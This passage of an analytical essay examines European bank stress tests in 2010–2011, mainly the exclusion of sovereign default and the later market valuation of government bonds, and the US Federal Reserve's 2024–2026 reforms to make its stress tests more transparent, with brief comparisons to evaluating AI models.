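After the summer of 2011, many banks could hardly borrow. In December the EBA told them to raise more capital, and this time it valued the government bonds in both their trading and banking books at market prices from the end of September.

| | July 2010 | July 2011 | December 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core Tier 1 | 9% core Tier 1 |
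| Recession scenario | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government bonds in the banking book | No loss | Money set aside according to credit rating | Valued at market prices |
| Total shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion | €114.7 billion |

The earlier treatment of bonds explains only part of the increase. Of the €114.7 billion, €30 billion was for Greek banks and came from Greece's international rescue programme. Enria attributed the rest in roughly equal parts to the higher threshold, new rules that gave some assets a higher risk weight, and the bonds, so the bonds' share was about €28 billion. Bond prices had also fallen since July, but €28 billion is still eleven times the entire shortfall that the EBA had reported five months earlier.

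The July figure was low partly because banks had prepared for the test. Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. The EBA let them count capital raised by the end of April, and banks raised about €50 billion in those four months. The new capital made the banks safer, so the test did some good even though its scope was too narrow.

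### Why the authorities left default out

In 2010, unnamed sources told the news agency MNI that banks did not have to mark down the bonds in their banking books because nobody expected a default or was testing for one, ForexLive reported. Not expecting a default is a poor reason on its own, because a stress test that covered only expected events would be pointless. CEBS itself described its scenarios as "what-if" situations that were not very likely to happen.

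A better argument was that Europe had just set up a rescue fund which, with money from the International Monetary Fund, could lend up to €720 billion. Blundell-Wignall and Slovik calculated that this would more than cover the needs of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain until the end of 2011, and they thought it reasonable to assume no default before then. They were right, but investors also cared about what would happen when the rescue money ran out. The 2011 test covered the period to the end of 2012, and in March 2012 Greece made private investors give up more than half the face value of their Greek bonds.

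The EBA gave a more political reason in its 2011 report, writing that its scenario was "in line with the commitment" of the EU to prevent a member state from defaulting. If an official European body had published an estimate of the losses from a Greek default, investors might have concluded that the EU expected one. They could then have sold Greek bonds, making it more expensive for Greece to borrow and a default more likely. Worse test results would also have obliged governments to find money for their banks when several could barely pay their own bills.

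The danger of starting a panic was real, and a responsible regulator should take it seriously. But the authorities also had a conflict of interest. The EU's finance ministers had commissioned the 2010 test, which treated their own governments' debts as safe. If it had included default, the national supervisors who ran it would have had to explain why they had let their banks buy so many of these bonds. The EBA's report shows only that the scenario respected the EU's promise, so outsiders can't tell how much these interests mattered.

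The December exercise suggests that CEBS could have applied its own price falls to both books in 2010 without publishing a default scenario. The EBA used market prices without predicting that any government would default, and it stated in *The EBA publishes Recommendation and final results of bank recapitalisation plan* that the extra capital was "explicitly not designed to cover losses in sovereigns", meaning government debt. CEBS could have given a similar explanation, though it would still have had to report worse results.

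### What outsiders could work out for themselves

The authorities did publish detailed information about the government debt each bank held. CEBS welcomed this in 2010, and in 2011 the EBA asked banks for enough detail to let outsiders calculate losses with other methods and scenarios. For example, *Results of the 2011 EBA EU-wide stress test*, a sheet from the German bank Helaba, divides the bank's government debt by years to repayment and by accounting category.

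Blundell-Wignall and Slovik had already done such a calculation for the 2010 test. They applied the official price falls to the banking book as well, which raised the loss from about €26 billion to €165 billion, or more than 14% of the banks' Tier 1 capital. Most banks could have absorbed this, because after the official test the 91 banks together had about €388 billion more capital than the threshold required. But the losses would have been uneven, since banks tend to buy their own government's bonds.

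The second column of the next table gives Blundell-Wignall and Slovik's figures for these holdings. Readers can multiply them by the official price fall or by one they find more realistic, such as 50%.

| Banks in | Own government's debt, as a share of Tier 1 capital | Official price fall | Capital lost at the official fall | Capital lost if prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 226% | 23.1% | 52% | 113% |
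| Italy | 157% | 7.4% | 12% | 79% |
| Spain | 113% | 12.0% | 14% | 57% |
| Portugal | 69% | 14.1% | 10% | 35% |
| Ireland | 26% | 12.8% | 3% | 13% |

If Greek bonds lost half their value, Greek banks would lose more than their entire capital. The authorities did not have to publish that conclusion, because readers could reach it in one step. Leaving it to readers was an unusually good remedy for a bad exclusion, because it let the authorities avoid the political damage of a default scenario without keeping the danger secret.

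Readers could not assess every risk from the published holdings. The EBA warned that the indirect effects of a government debt crisis, such as lenders refusing to fund banks, might be larger than the direct losses. Its summary report gave only combined figures for all banks on when their debts fell due, so a reader could not have used it to find out how soon Dexia would need new loans.

It is harder to give outsiders the same opportunity with AI models. A bank's bond holdings exist before any test, and anyone with the figures can estimate the loss by multiplying them by a price fall. But nobody can calculate from a chatbot's scores on other subjects how often it encourages self-harm. Outsiders would need the model itself, or records of its conversations, to run the test that the developer or regulator left out.

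### The American dispute over scenarios and models

In the United States, banks have complained that they could see too little of the test. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, tests large banks every year and uses the results to set how much capital each must hold above the legal minimum. It also builds the models that estimate losses in each scenario. A bank could therefore receive a higher requirement without being able to check the calculation.

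In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise its bank stress test. Groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued it the same month, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. They argued that the test's secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules, as Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* explains. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of bank supervision, later regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

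In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions of its stress test models, and to ask for public comments each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. When it asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios, it received only five, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. At least one came from trade groups, since a joint submission by SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, and other business groups mentions such a letter. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that the final scenarios were much like the proposed ones.

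The banks' total capital fell less in the June 2026 stress test than in any year's test since a 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The result did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the requirements until 2027 while it rewrote the rules.

The Federal Reserve adopted the new rules, which closely follow the proposals, by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 the Fed will also base each bank's requirement on the average of its last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that the changes would seriously weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

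### Whether banks will adjust to a known test

One argument for secrecy is that banks will arrange their business to suit a test they know in advance. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in a recession, but the published model wrongly predicts 2% for the second kind. A bank that moves €10 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its predicted loss from €500 million to €200 million. It can then hold less capital, although its real risk is the same. If every large bank does this, they will all have too little capital for the same kind of loan.

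Blundell-Wignall and Slovik observed that banks often moved assets from one accounting category to another to get a better valuation. In December 2011 the EBA guarded against this by basing its capital requirement on the bonds a bank had owned at the end of September, so selling them afterwards did not reduce the requirement.

The banks reply that openness makes the test more accurate. If the model is wrong about the second kind of loan, outsiders can find the mistake only if they can see the model. In a joint statement welcoming the new rules, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association added that openness also helps banks plan their capital. Fairness matters too, because a bank should be able to challenge a calculation that limits what it may pay its shareholders.

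Both arguments are sound, and the trade-off resembles the one between published and secret tests of AI models. Publishing the stress-test models works best when people without a stake in the result read them. Banks have much more reason to report a model that exaggerates their losses than one that understates them, so if most comments come from banks, the corrections will tend to make the test easier. The first year drew only five comments, so the Federal Reserve may need to pay independent researchers to look for the errors that banks have little reason to report.

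The Federal Reserve could also publish the models but announce one extra scenario only after the date on which it records what banks own. Banks could then challenge the calculations without being able to prepare for every scenario. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Federal Reserve to use the test as a flexible way to find weaknesses instead of using it to set capital requirements. Supervisors could then change the scenarios whenever a new danger appeared, and banks would gain less by preparing for any one of them. But a bank that did badly would no longer automatically have to hold more capital, so the test would protect depositors only if supervisors acted on what they found.
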